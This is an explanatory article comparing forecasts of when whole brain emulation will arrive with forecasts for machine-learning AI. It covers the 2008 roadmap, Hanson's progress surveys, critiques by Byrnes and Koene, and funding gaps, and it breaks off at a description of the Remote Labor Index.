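# Forecasts of when whole brain emulation will arrive, compared with AI built from scratch

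## What brain emulation is and what it would mean for it to come before AI

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for scanning a brain in fine detail, building a software model from the scan, and running the model on a computer so that it behaves as the original brain does. Popular writing often calls this mind uploading. Nobody has done it for a human brain, which has about 86 billion neurons, the nerve cells that signal to one another across junctions called synapses. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

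Much of the technical discussion of whole brain emulation goes back to a workshop held in May 2007 by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) turned its discussions into a roadmap with definitions, a list of the technologies required and rough dates. They also said that artificial intelligence might overtake emulation. Researchers and futurists have argued ever since about which will come first, often while meaning different things by "emulation".

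### Emulation and simulation

The term "emulation" comes from computing, where one machine can run another's software by imitating that machine's low-level functions. An emulator of an old computer reproduces what the processor and memory did with each bit of data, without modeling the voltages inside the chips. Sandberg and Bostrom apply the idea to brains. In their usage, a simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation mimics the internal causal process that produces them, at some chosen level of description.

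Sandberg and Bostrom also define simulation and emulation formally. A system's state x changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input, and its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own rule F, simulates the first if it starts from a matching state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the first only if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a relabelling of the states. No brain model is likely to meet this definition strictly. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny differences at the start grow until the two runs diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, on which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation then does something the original brain might have done, though perhaps not exactly what it would have done.

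Zanichelli and colleagues keep this distinction and illustrate it with a language model (a program that learns to continue text) trained on one person's diary. The model can copy the diarist's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will probably make something up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report having none. A diary contains too little information to determine its writer's brain structure.

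### Scanning, translating, running

According to the 2008 roadmap, an emulation project must be able to scan a brain, translate the scan into a model, and run the model.

With current methods, scanning destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into slices that are often only tens of nanometres thick, and image every slice with an electron microscope. To translate the images into a model, software first traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people then correct its mistakes, which is called proofreading. This produces a connectome, a map of all the neurons and the synapses between them. Modellers must then work out what type each cell is, how strong each synapse is, and which equations describe their behaviour. Running the model requires a large computer. Anything longer than a brief test also requires a simulated or robotic body, because people deprived of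 sensation or movement show mental deficits within days.

Sandberg and Bostrom propose that a complete database of the brain's parts, together with the "update rules" by which neurons and synapses change state from moment to moment, would be enough to emulate it. Intelligence would then emerge from the parts whether or not anyone understood how the brain produces it. They concede that some functional understanding is necessary in practice, if only to know which data to collect and how to test the result.

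Whole brain emulation also depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that details below some size don't matter to the behaviour of the whole. Computers have this property, so an emulator can simulate a computer's bits without simulating its electric currents. Turbulent fluids lack it, and nobody can predict the large swirls without computing the small ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if brains resembled turbulence in this way.

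Zanichelli and colleagues divide the work differently, treating the recording of activity in living brains as a separate capability, alongside mapping structure and running the model. They do this because electron microscope images show the shapes of cells but very little of their chemistry, and nobody can yet reliably infer how a neuron will behave from its shape. Sandberg and Bostrom had already identified that inference as the hardest and least understood part of interpreting a scan, and it was still unsolved seventeen years later.

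### How much detail an emulation needs

John Fiala, a participant in the 2007 workshop, proposed a scale for how detailed an emulation must be, and the roadmap adopted it with some changes. The scale runs from level 1, which represents whole mental functions as modules, to level 11, which represents the quantum states of molecules. At coarse levels the modeller must understand what each module does, while fine levels rely on better-known physics but need enormous amounts of data and computing power. Most of the debate concerns three levels in the middle. The table gives the roadmap's estimates of the computing power each would need for a human brain, in FLOPS (floating-point operations per second).

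| Level | What the model keeps track of | Computing demand |
|---|---|---|
| 4, spiking neural network | Which neurons connect, how strongly, and when each one fires | 10¹⁸ FLOPS |
| 5, electrophysiology | Also the voltages, electric currents and ion channels in each part of a neuron | 10²² FLOPS |
| 6, metabolome | Also the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules in each part | 10²⁵ FLOPS |

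A typical level 4 neuron is little more than a point that adds up incoming signals and fires a pulse when the total crosses a threshold. Level 5 divides the neuron into compartments, like segments of a branching electric cable, because the neuron's branches seem to do some computing of their own. Level 6 adds the chemistry inside those compartments.

An informal poll at the workshop produced a consensus for levels 4 to 6. Two participants thought coarser models might be enough, and two others thought the first emulations might need some elements from levels 8 or 9. Fiala thought level 4 was the coarsest level that could capture what is specific to an individual brain, and that a full account probably required level 6 or finer. The roadmap acknowledges only thirteen participants by name, so the poll is better evidence of what interested specialists assumed in 2007 than of what brains require.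 The consensus range is also very wide, since level 6 needs ten million times the computing power of level 4. On the roadmap's faster hardware trend, that difference moves the earliest date for a million-dollar machine from 2019 to 2044.

### Frozen, generic and personal emulations

Brains change at several speeds as they run. A neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds. Synapses strengthen or weaken temporarily over a few seconds or less, and more lastingly over minutes to hours. Over days to weeks, some connections grow and others disappear. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, describes these timescales and says that the slower the process, the less well scientists understand it.

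A fixed-synapse emulation leaves out the slower changes, so it can process signals but cannot learn. According to the memo, it would behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. Sandberg and Bostrom expected "a severely confused mind, trapped in anterograde amnesia", unable to form new lasting memories. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *Notable progress has been made in whole brain emulation*, wondered how such an emulation would compare with a language model whose weights, the numbers adjusted in training, stay frozen in use. Frozen language models do plenty of useful work, but the comparison probably makes the frozen emulation look more capable than it would be. A language model can reread the whole conversation as text at every step, while a brain has no transcript and depends on changed synapses to recall anything that has left its ongoing activity.

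Emulations also differ in whose brain they reproduce. A generic emulation combines data from many individuals and preserves no one's memories or personality. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will almost certainly have to pool data from many brains to get everything they need. A person emulation reproduces one individual, including their memories and personality. A flawed copy of a person would fall between the two. Bostrom, in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014), thought it likely that the technology would produce a "distorted human-ish mind" before it could carry over anyone's beliefs, desires and personality intact.

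A species-generic human emulation doesn't reproduce any particular person, but under the roadmap's success criteria it shows the full range of typical human behaviour and can learn as a human does. An emulation made from a scan of a specific person might hold a lifetime of memories but be unable to add to them if it runs with fixed synapses.

Forecast dates depend heavily on which kind of emulation the forecaster means. Schons gives the late 2040s for the first human emulation, which would be a generic one. In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists, of whom 230 finished the questionnaire. Their questionnaire defined an emulation as a digital brain whose responses nobody could tell apart from those of the biological brain it copied, which is close to a person emulation. The median respondent gave even odds of a human emulation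 by 2125.

Definitions cannot explain all of that gap of more than 75 years. Schons calls the late-2040s date optimistic, makes it depend on earlier success with a brain of under a million neurons, and says the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years, to as late as about 2100. The neuroscientists were answering a broader survey about memory, and some complained that "emulation" was ambiguous. Even a single forecast's definition of emulation can be unclear. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* interprets Schons as predicting something close to a fixed-synapse emulation, but Schons lists changes in neural wiring among the components any viable emulation must include.

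### The AI on the other side of the comparison

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, separates emulation from two other routes to human-level AI. De novo AI is built from the ground up, without copying a particular brain. Today that means machine learning, in which programs improve by training on data. Neuromorphic AI borrows some of the brain's principles without reproducing any one brain. Eth places a generic emulation between neuromorphic AI and emulation proper, so a forecaster who requires a copy of a real person might not count it as emulation.

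The border between de novo and neuromorphic AI is also blurred. Today's language models are large artificial neural networks, which began as a crude abstraction of real neurons. They still count as de novo AI because their architecture no longer follows the brain's in any detail. Schons compares them to aeroplanes, which fly without feathers or flapping wings.

Human-level AI has no single definition either. Bostrom's article for The Conversation uses a practical one, a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Eth sets a higher standard, intelligence at least equal to a human's in most or all respects. Both definitions are based on performance, so a de novo system could meet them without teaching us anything about any brain. An emulation is judged mainly by how it works, so a model could qualify as one even if it were useless as a worker.

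### Two finishing lines

Whether brain emulation comes before AI depends on what emulation has to achieve. The standard could be a demonstration, in which a model of a human brain behaves convincingly for a few seconds or minutes, or a working emulation, which keeps running, learns, and can do a job.

Even the demonstration needs a standard of fidelity, because without one it has arguably happened already. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors. Schons reports that it simulated about five minutes of brain time at 1/120 of natural speed, which works out at ten hours of computing. The model was the size of a human brain but not a copy of one, because the researchers had estimated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, between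 a fifth and a tenth of the real number. Of the roadmap's success criteria, the closest to a genuine demonstration is a "functional brain emulation", which is built from a real brain's data and is accurate enough to produce typical activity such as deep sleep or wakefulness. A stricter standard might exclude even that if the synapses were fixed, since Zanichelli and colleagues put a completely static network at the "pure simulation" end of their scale for plasticity.

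The closest criterion for a working emulation is what Sandberg and Bostrom call social role-fit, the ability to perform all the tasks of some normally human job. (They also call this "person emulation", which is confusing because a generic emulation might manage it.) Social role-fit requires the slow update rules that a demonstration can skip. A working emulation also has to be affordable. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that early emulations would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run, and at that price very few jobs would be worth giving them.

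Human-level AI could arrive before both emulation milestones, after both, or between them. If it arrives between them, whether emulation came first depends on which milestone is used. According to the memo, most published timelines for human emulation refer to the few-seconds version. Comparing those dates with forecasts of AI that can do most jobs sets an easy milestone against a hard one, which makes emulation look closer to coming first than it is.

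The size of the lead also matters. A lead of a few months would not produce the society in the economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, where emulations do almost all the work. Eth points out that this scenario assumes emulation arrives long before de novo AI otherwise would, because the cost of emulations must first fall below human wages and the economy must then adjust to them.

Four views about the timing of emulation and AI recur in the literature, and some are compatible. The first is that emulation could arrive before AI, because copying a brain may take less insight than designing a mind. The second is that machine learning will reach human level while emulation is still unfinished. The third is that advanced AI will complete the remaining science and engineering for emulation within years of its own arrival. The fourth, which concerns only emulation, is that emulating a human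 brain is decades or even a century away because the biology is so hard.

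## The case that emulation could come first

The argument that emulation could arrive before AI is that copying a brain would take enormous amounts of data and computing but no theory of how intelligence works. Designing a mind seemed to require such a theory, and AI researchers in the 2000s appeared to be making very slow progress toward one. Sandberg and Bostrom made the case for copying in 2008 but did not predict that emulation would come first. Robin Hanson did predict this, and added an estimate of how slowly AI was progressing.

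### Copying without a theory of intelligence

Sandberg and Bostrom start from the physical Church-Turing thesis, the claim that a general-purpose computer can compute anything a physical system computes. If a brain's activity is such a computation, some program can reproduce it, though that program might be too expensive to run.

Their claim that a parts list and update rules would be enough rests on a distinction between knowing the brain's details and having a functional understanding of it. An emulation would need only the details, such as how a piece of cortex is laid out and how it responds to signals. Its builders would not need the functional understanding that explains why the cortex is laid out that way.

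In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson described an emulation to Horgan as a port of the brain's software to new hardware. A company can similarly keep using an old payroll program by emulating the old machine on a new one, even if nobody left at the company can read the code.

Copying a brain this way only works if researchers can ignore most of what goes on inside a cell. Hanson's *How To Not Die (Soon)* (2020) gives an evolutionary reason to expect that they can. Large animals are made of cells whose basic design dates from single-celled life, so most of a neuron's machinery serves to keep the cell alive. Evolution made fairly modest changes to let neurons store states and signal to one another. Engineers insulate wires to keep other processes from disturbing the signals, and Hanson expects that evolution did much the same. If so, researchers could "follow the wires" from one signal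 to the next and ignore the surrounding chemistry.

Hanson's evidence is that this approach has already produced artificial eyes and ears. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because an artificial ear sends signals to a living brain, which learns to interpret them. A replacement for the brain would have no living brain to interpret its signals.

Copying a brain also requires a theory of how neurons work, even if it doesn't require a theory of intelligence. In a talk on his book *The Age of Em*, Hanson says that an emulation needs a good model of every kind of brain cell. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom could name only a few small circuits whose models came close to the complexity of the real thing, such as the ganglion that controls a lobster's stomach and the swimming network in a lamprey's spinal cord.

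Nobody has shown that building an emulation would require understanding intelligence, so the premise still holds in its narrow form. But it favours emulation only if AI developers do need that understanding, and with machine learning they largely don't. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training objective, and its abilities develop during training. They can explain only a little of how the resulting model works. In 2008, avoiding the need for a theory of intelligence looked like a special advantage of copying brains, but it is no longer unique to emulation.

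### A goal with a measurable distance

Sandberg and Bostrom also thought emulation was easier to plan for. It had a well-defined goal that engineers might reach by extending existing technologies, whereas AI had no "clear metric of how far we are from success". A forecaster in 2008 could look up the resolution of electron microscopes, the speed of image-processing software and the price of computing, and compare each with what emulating a human brain would require. All three were improving, and the roadmap extrapolated from these trends to produce tables of estimated dates.

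AI offered nothing similar. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson told the research group AI Impacts that people in the 1960s thought a machine that could play chess well could do anything. Chess programs later beat the world champion but still could not hold a conversation, so a researcher could measure progress at chess precisely and learn almost nothing about how far away human-level AI was.

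The contrast was never quite as sharp as the roadmap implied. The workshop's participants could measure the rate of progress much better than they could estimate how much progress emulation required, because the computing power needed differs ten-million-fold between levels 4 and 6. The trends also covered only the inputs that engineers supply. Nobody had a trend for how fast neuroscientists were working out the update rules of different cell types, and without those rules even a perfect scan can't be run as an emulation.

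AI has since gained its own metrics. The evaluation group METR measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, based on how long the tasks take a skilled person. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported a survey that asked its panel to forecast progress on this benchmark and the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for human-level AI. METR's tasks come mostly from software work, so this benchmark, too, measures only part of the progress needed. Still, people can now draw trend lines for AI much as Sandberg and Bostrom did for microscopes and computers, so this part of the 2008 case no longer holds.

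### Hanson's estimate for AI

Hanson had made a rough estimate of AI's progress before such benchmarks existed. He worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, at Lockheed and then at NASA, and went back to an AI conference in 2012. In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), he guessed that over the previous twenty years AI had covered 5–10% of the distance from its starting point to human-level ability, at least in the areas he knew best. He saw no sign of acceleration. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed.

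Over the next five years Hanson asked other experts the same question when he met them at talks and workshops, and collected about fifteen answers. He asked them to judge their subfield as people had conceived of it twenty years earlier, so that they couldn't redefine it to fit whatever had gone well.

If a subfield covers a fraction f of the distance in twenty years and keeps the same pace, it will cover the whole distance in 20/f years. An answer of 10% gives 200 years, and an answer of 5% gives 400. Subtracting the twenty years already spent leaves 180 to 380 years from 2012. The table applies the formula to some of the answers in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*, counting from the start of each expert's twenty-year period.

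| Subfield | Expert and year asked | Distance covered in 20 years | Whole journey | Implied date of human-level ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings, 2013 | Already past human level | – | Before 1993 |
| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | 100 years | 2093 |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | 200 years | 2192 |
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | 400 years | 2392 |
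| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Under 1% | Over 2,000 years | After 3994 |

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) gives a median of 372 years from 2020 for Hanson's whole survey. That is 2392, the same year Mitchell's answer implies.

Hanson expected emulation to arrive well before AI built from scratch. In the introduction to *The Age of Em* (2016), he guessed that the first robots able to replace human workers wholesale would be brain emulations, which he called "ems", and that they would arrive "within roughly a century or so". In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner* (2017), he estimated that computers would become as capable as the brain in about a century if emulation succeeds, and in two to four centuries if it doesn't. On those estimates, emulation could arrive almost a century late and still come first.

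Hanson at least compares similar milestones. By his definition, an em copies a particular person and can do useful jobs, so he is comparing a working emulation, rather than a brief demonstration, with AI that can do most human work.

Hanson derived the AI figure from the progress of past decades, but he offered the century for emulation as a guess. If neuroscientists in 2016 had reported covering 10% of the distance to adequate models of brain cells in twenty years, the same formula would have put emulation 180 years away, inside his range for AI. His dates for emulation also changed. In the 2020 post he wrote that tracing the brain's signals might take a century or more, and that artificial brains might arrive within a few centuries. On those numbers, emulation and AI are about equally likely to come first, even if AI is as slow as he believed.

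### Why it was reasonable before deep learning

The most impressive demonstration Hanson saw at the 2012 conference was a system that wrote sentences describing short videos. Human judges rated 2,247 pairs of videos and sentences. They found the sentence true in 26.7% of pairs, and found that it described something important in the video in only 7.9%. Hanson called this "actually pretty impressive", which it was by the standards of the time. Later that year a deep neural network won ImageNet, the main image-recognition contest, by a wide margin, and the field began to change. Someone forecasting in the summer of 2012 had little reason to expect that.

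Hanson had also learned to distrust AI demonstrations. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, his contribution to a set of expert forecasts from the early 2020s, he recalls reading about dramatic new AI systems in 1983 as a 25-year-old physics student. He concluded that machines must be close to out-thinking people, left for Silicon Valley and spent nine years in AI research. He says that equally striking demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950, and that each time people underestimated how far AI still had to go because introspection hides most of the mind's complexity.

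In the 2019 interview, Hanson also argued against human-level AI arriving unexpectedly soon. If it depended on a single breakthrough that could come at any moment, with an average wait of two hundred years, the chance in any given year would be 0.5%. If it depended on many small advances, the total time would vary far less, perhaps by 10% either way, and the chance of arrival in the next few years would be close to zero. Hanson thought the record of innovation supported the view that progress comes from many small advances. The best locomotives improved mostly in small steps after about 1800, and in every academic field the most-cited papers receive only a modest share of all citations.

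Hanson's view of the brain also suggested that emulation could come first. According to *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson* (2016), notes published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he thought the brain contained many modules with different structures, several of which might contribute to a single task. Improving one module would then do little for the whole system, and AI researchers would have to build the equivalents one by one. Emulation avoids this work because a scan captures all the modules at once.

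These were sensible inferences from the history of AI up to about 2012. They depended on AI continuing to progress as it had before, and above all on progress in one subfield doing little for the others. Deep learning broke that pattern. Similar networks trained in similar ways brought large gains in vision, speech, translation and game-playing within a few years, and language models then combined many abilities in one system.

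### Where the extrapolation failed

Critics objected to Hanson's survey well before language models became famous. In a 2016 review of AI forecasts, Open Philanthropy listed it among surveys that had no objective criteria for choosing participants, who in Hanson's case were people he "happened to ask". AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* suggests that his conversational method may have encouraged people to agree with him, since their answers matched his own views. According to *AGI Timelines* (2016), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, the blogger Scott Alexander complained that Hanson had set aside surveys with validated methods in favour of an informal one that suited him better.

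Hanson replied that experts who gave direct forecasts of 40 or 50 years contradicted themselves when the wording of the question changed. In one survey, they expected it to take roughly twice as long for most people to lose their jobs as for computers to be able to do nearly everything. He therefore trusted reports of past progress more than predictions, and trusted people with long experience most.

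A formal survey of machine learning researchers in 2016 put that preference to the test by asking how far each subfield had come since the respondent joined it. AI Impacts ran the answers through essentially the same formula:

| Respondents in the 2016 survey | Number | Median years from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 107 | 36 | 2056 |
| Under 10 years in the subfield | 69 | 24 | 2044 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 | 2106 |
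| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 | 2162 |

Veterans gave longer timelines, as Hanson had predicted. Newcomers may overrate recent work, but accelerating progress would produce the same pattern even if everyone reported accurately. If a subfield moved slowly for fifteen years and then quickly for five, a researcher who was there for all twenty will report a lower average rate of progress than one who arrived for the last five. Extrapolating from the veteran's average assumes that progress will slow down again. Two-thirds of all respondents said their subfield was speeding up.

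Hanson's own survey supports the same warning. His first respondents saw no acceleration, but the three who answered between July 2015 and July 2016, who worked in data analysis, language and robotics, all said progress had sped up in the previous few years.

Even mild, steady acceleration can cut this kind of estimate from centuries to decades. Suppose a subfield has covered 5% of the distance and is moving at 0.25% a year. At a constant speed, the other 95% takes 380 years. If the speed doubles every ten years, it takes about 48. The doubling time here is only illustrative.

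AI has since learned to use language much sooner than researchers' estimates implied. Cardie's answer implied human-level ability in 2093, and in 2016 Henry Kautz gave a lower figure for language, 10%, which implies 2196. Language models now translate, summarise, answer questions and hold long conversations at least as well as most people, which would have met any goal that researchers in the field had in the 1990s. Robotic grasping has improved much more slowly. Hanson's survey may well have ranked the subfields in roughly the right order of difficulty, but the estimate of centuries was wrong for a large part of what people do at work. The case for emulation coming first depended on that estimate, because emulation was itself expected to take about a century.

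### Later statements by Hanson and Sandberg

Hanson has not abandoned the view that emulation could come first. For a time he grew more confident in his scenario, though he also changed his claim. In the book, he gave at least a 5% chance that his analysis would usefully describe the future, without assuming that emulation arrives first. Hanson's *Why Age of Em Will Happen* (2019) raised this to 80%, but its new argument didn't require ems to come first. He expected them to compete well against other software whenever they appeared, and to win back many mental tasks that people had by then lost to computers. He thought the book would still be a fairly good guide even if ems earned only 10% of the world's income.

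By the early 2020s he thought emulation only "a bit more likely" than AI built on language models to reach human level first. In the set of expert forecasts, written when the text generator GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news, he put his median date for human-level AI at about 2150 and offered to bet against its arrival within thirty years. He preferred to judge progress by AI's share of world income rather than by demonstrations. That share was still tiny compared with that of human workers, and he would start to worry about displacement when it became large. Income shares are hard to fake, but they lag behind ability because firms take years to reorganise around a new technology.

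AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* reports that as of 2024 Hanson still expected ems before other forms of cheap AGI. Under that forecast, an expensive AI could still come earlier. He may have shortened his timeline for AI around then. The notes for his appearance on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution list "achieving full human level AI in the next 60-90 years" as a topic. That would be several decades sooner than 2150, though a topic heading is weak evidence of a forecast.

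Sandberg had less to retract, since the roadmap he wrote with Bostrom had already allowed that AI might overtake emulation. AISafety.info gives his median date for emulation as 2064. That is far more optimistic about emulation than Hanson's 2020 post, but it is compatible with AI arriving decades earlier.

Hanson also bet the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett that ems will come before de novo AGI. The forecasting site Metaculus hosts Barnett's question *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*. By October 2024, 71 forecasters had together put Hanson's chance of winning at 3%.

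## The case that machine learning comes first

The argument that AI will arrive first is older than deep learning. Originally, it was mainly that scientists would learn enough from the brain to build an intelligent machine before they knew enough to copy a brain. Machine learning has since advanced so quickly, and with so little help from neuroscience, that people who expect AI first hardly need that argument any more. It still matters for forecasting what would happen if machine learning slowed down.

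### Spillover from brain research

Bostrom made this argument early, in *Superintelligence* (2014) and more briefly in an article for The Conversation. He expected partial results from a brain emulation project to lead to neuromorphic AI before the project could produce even a distorted, roughly human mind. AI developers would need only the brain's basic computational principles, and they already knew some of these: that the brain is a neural network, that it learns by reinforcement (repeating what brings reward), and that it processes perception in a hierarchy. Bostrom thought a few more might be enough. But he wrote that nobody knew which path would reach human-level intelligence first.

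*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the fullest version of the argument. It uses "partial brain emulation" for anything that captures some of what makes human brains powerful, even an accurate long-term model of a single neuron. Parts of the brain differ in size, speed, rarity and how easily instruments can reach them, so researchers will be able to model some of them years before others. To avoid spillover, a project would have to jump from almost no usable knowledge to a complete emulation. That could happen if, say, 95% of the work went into building a scanner that produced no data until the end, but the essay calls this very unlikely.

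The argument assumes that what researchers learn early will be useful to AI developers, but it might not be. Eth points out that neuromorphic AI requires more conceptual understanding of the brain than emulation does, while emulation requires more detailed knowledge of it. A project could map wiring and count ion channels for decades without discovering any principle that AI developers could use. The essay partly accepts this, allowing that mapping connectomes might be an exception if nobody tries to work out the brain's learning algorithms from the maps.

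Progress in AI since 2014 isn't a very good test of whether emulation research spills over into AI. The advances behind today's language models came mostly from AI engineers using more data and bigger computers, and emulation research contributed very little.

### What engineers can leave out

Schons's comparison of language models with aeroplanes suggests another reason to expect AI first. The Wright brothers needed lift, thrust and a way to steer, but they could ignore how a bird grows its feathers or how its muscles burn sugar. Someone trying to build a working copy of a pigeon would have to reproduce these processes or find out which parts didn't affect its behaviour. Similarly, an AI developer who can't understand some mechanism in the brain can use anything else that does the job, but someone trying to emulate the brain doesn't have that freedom.

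The analogy with flight shows that engineers don't have to copy nature, but not that designing from scratch is quicker. Aircraft designers had wind tunnels and usable measurements of lift, while AI researchers in 2008 had nothing similar for thought, which is partly why Hanson expected them to take centuries. Aeroplanes are also useful without doing much of what birds do, such as landing on twigs or living on seeds. Human-level AI has to do most human cognitive work, so its developers can leave out many of the brain's mechanisms but few of its abilities.

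Training removed much of this difficulty, because it searches for a working design without anyone needing a theory of it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered an extreme version of such a search, rerunning the evolution of intelligence on a computer. According to the summary in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014), he judged that this would take too much computing power to be feasible for about a century, unless someone made it much more efficient. A commenter there compared Bostrom's estimate of 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ FLOPS running for a year with the roughly 10²⁰ FLOPS that $500 billion would have bought, a shortfall by a factor of 10¹⁰ to 10²⁰.

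The commenter then looked for ways to reduce the computation needed. Evolution relies on random mutations, whereas gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, calculates how to change every parameter to reduce the network's errors. That might cut the computation by a factor of 10¹⁰. Testing each candidate for an hour instead of a lifetime might cut it by another factor of 10⁵. Together these reductions would close the gap at the low end of Bostrom's range and narrow it to a factor of 10⁵ at the high end.

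Another commenter objected that computing power was the easy part, and that nobody knew how to design tests that favour general intelligence over specialised tricks. Training language models on human writing largely avoided this problem, because predicting the next word of a proof, a joke or a legal contract takes many different abilities. This training doesn't require knowledge of brain biology, such as what ion channels do.

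### Whether emulation requires understanding

The strength of the spillover argument depends on whether Sandberg and Bostrom were right that people could copy a brain without understanding it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's algorithms, disagreed in 2021. People can run a program they don't understand, like the payroll software in Hanson's comparison, because engineers know exactly how a processor executes each instruction. Nobody understands neurons that well, and Byrnes doubts that anyone will by studying neurons alone.

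Randal Koene, the neuroengineer who coined the term "whole brain emulation", used to emphasise the roadmap's view but later decided it was "a bit naïve". On the podcast Brain Inspired, he said that researchers have to check that they collected the right data, converted the data correctly into parameters and chose the right kind of model. To test a model of one person's hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, they must first know how human hippocampi work in general. Koene still thinks they needn't understand what makes that person's brain unique, because the scan supplies that information.

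*8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (Byrnes, 2023) gives cases where building behaviour up from individual cells proved very hard. One is the release of breast milk. During suckling, oxytocin neurons in the hypothalamus fire together every few minutes and release a pulse of the hormone into the blood, which makes the milk flow. Although this behaviour can be described in one sentence, researchers took decades to reproduce it from the properties of the neurons, even with unusually easy access to the cells and a clear idea of the behaviour they were aiming for. In the 2008 model that finally reproduced it, the cells release chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals.

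Other cases show how easily an emulation project could measure the wrong thing. A new taste sets off chemical changes in certain neurons that last for up to eight hours, which seems to be how animals learn to avoid a food that makes them sick long after they eat it. A laboratory that recorded only the last few seconds of each neuron's inputs might be unable to make sense of its data. Even after decades of work, researchers do not fully understand what the ganglion controlling a lobster's stomach does, although it has only about thirty neurons and a known wiring diagram. The roadmap cites it as one of its few examples of a well-modelled circuit.

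The roadmap's approach seems to save work if the brain has few kinds of parts and many kinds of circuits, because modellers then have fewer parts to describe than functions to explain. Byrnes suspects that the two numbers are similar. He argues that the brain can't have more than hundreds or low thousands of different functional circuits, because the genome has only about 20,000 protein-coding genes to specify the whole body, including the brain.

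Many of these examples come from deep brain structures or small animal circuits, and an emulation could probably do useful work without some of them. Byrnes asks, for instance, who would care if an emulation couldn't learn to avoid bad food. But a modeller who doesn't know what a mechanism is for can't easily tell whether it is safe to leave out. Hanson expects people to solve such problems eventually, because brain cells are small and have limited complexity. In the passage of *The Age of Em* that Byrnes quotes, though, Hanson promises a detailed understanding of how cells process signals only "within a millennium at the most", which is much stronger support for emulation being possible than for it arriving early.

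Byrnes sees almost no chance of emulation arriving long before brain-like AI, and expects any lead to last a couple of years at most. He argues that people able to emulate a brain would already understand its learning algorithms, and could use them to build a brain-like AI without anyone's memories. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), he presumes that somebody would build this AI before the emulation was ready.

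Koene's argument has weaker consequences. Researchers might know enough to test a model hippocampus but too little to design one, just as a cardiologist can recognise a healthy heartbeat without being able to build a heart. Needing to understand the brain well enough to test models of it would delay emulation without necessarily helping AI developers. If Sandberg and Bostrom are right, emulation and AI are largely separate projects, and which arrives first depends on how quickly each progresses.

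Some researchers hope to use machine learning to fill in what they can't explain about the brain. A commenter on Byrnes's post describes how a workshop group on "Lo-Fi Uploading" would do this. The group would fill a mouse laboratory with cameras and sensors, then train a neural network to control a digital mouse until it behaved like the real one. This would require little neuroscience, but the result would be a simulation in the roadmap's sense unless the network also reproduced the mouse's internal processes. According to *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a human version that filled its gaps this way might behave like a person for thirty seconds and then slowly diverge.

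Training AI on brain recordings probably wouldn't be faster than building ordinary AI. Byrnes pointed out in 2021 that developers can train on 100,000 years of YouTube videos, while brain recordings are scarce and expensive. If training on recordings can produce a human-level mind, training on video and text probably can too, for much less money.

### Money and people

AI developers can sell an unfinished product. A language model that writes passable marketing copy has customers, and their payments help fund the next model. An emulation of a fruit fly has no comparable market, and neither would a human emulation that ran for only a few seconds. Emulation projects therefore depend on grants and patient investors until very late in their development.

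Far more people work on AI than on brain emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that there are fewer than 500 emulation specialists, while a single 2023 survey of AI researchers, one of several that 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews, covered thousands. In 2025 Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent well over $300 billion on capital investments, much of it on data centres for AI.

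The headcount exaggerates the gap somewhat, because other industries pay for much of what emulation needs. Chip makers build the computers, and AI researchers developed the image-recognition methods that trace neurons through brain scans. But hardly anyone outside the field has a commercial reason to work out the update rules for every type of human neuron. If emulation and AI are separate projects, as the roadmap implies, emulation has to arrive first with a tiny fraction of AI's resources.

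### AI in late 2026

The Remote Labor Index is useful for this comparison because it consists of paid work. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The professionals who originally did the projects took a median of 11.5 hours on each. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version.

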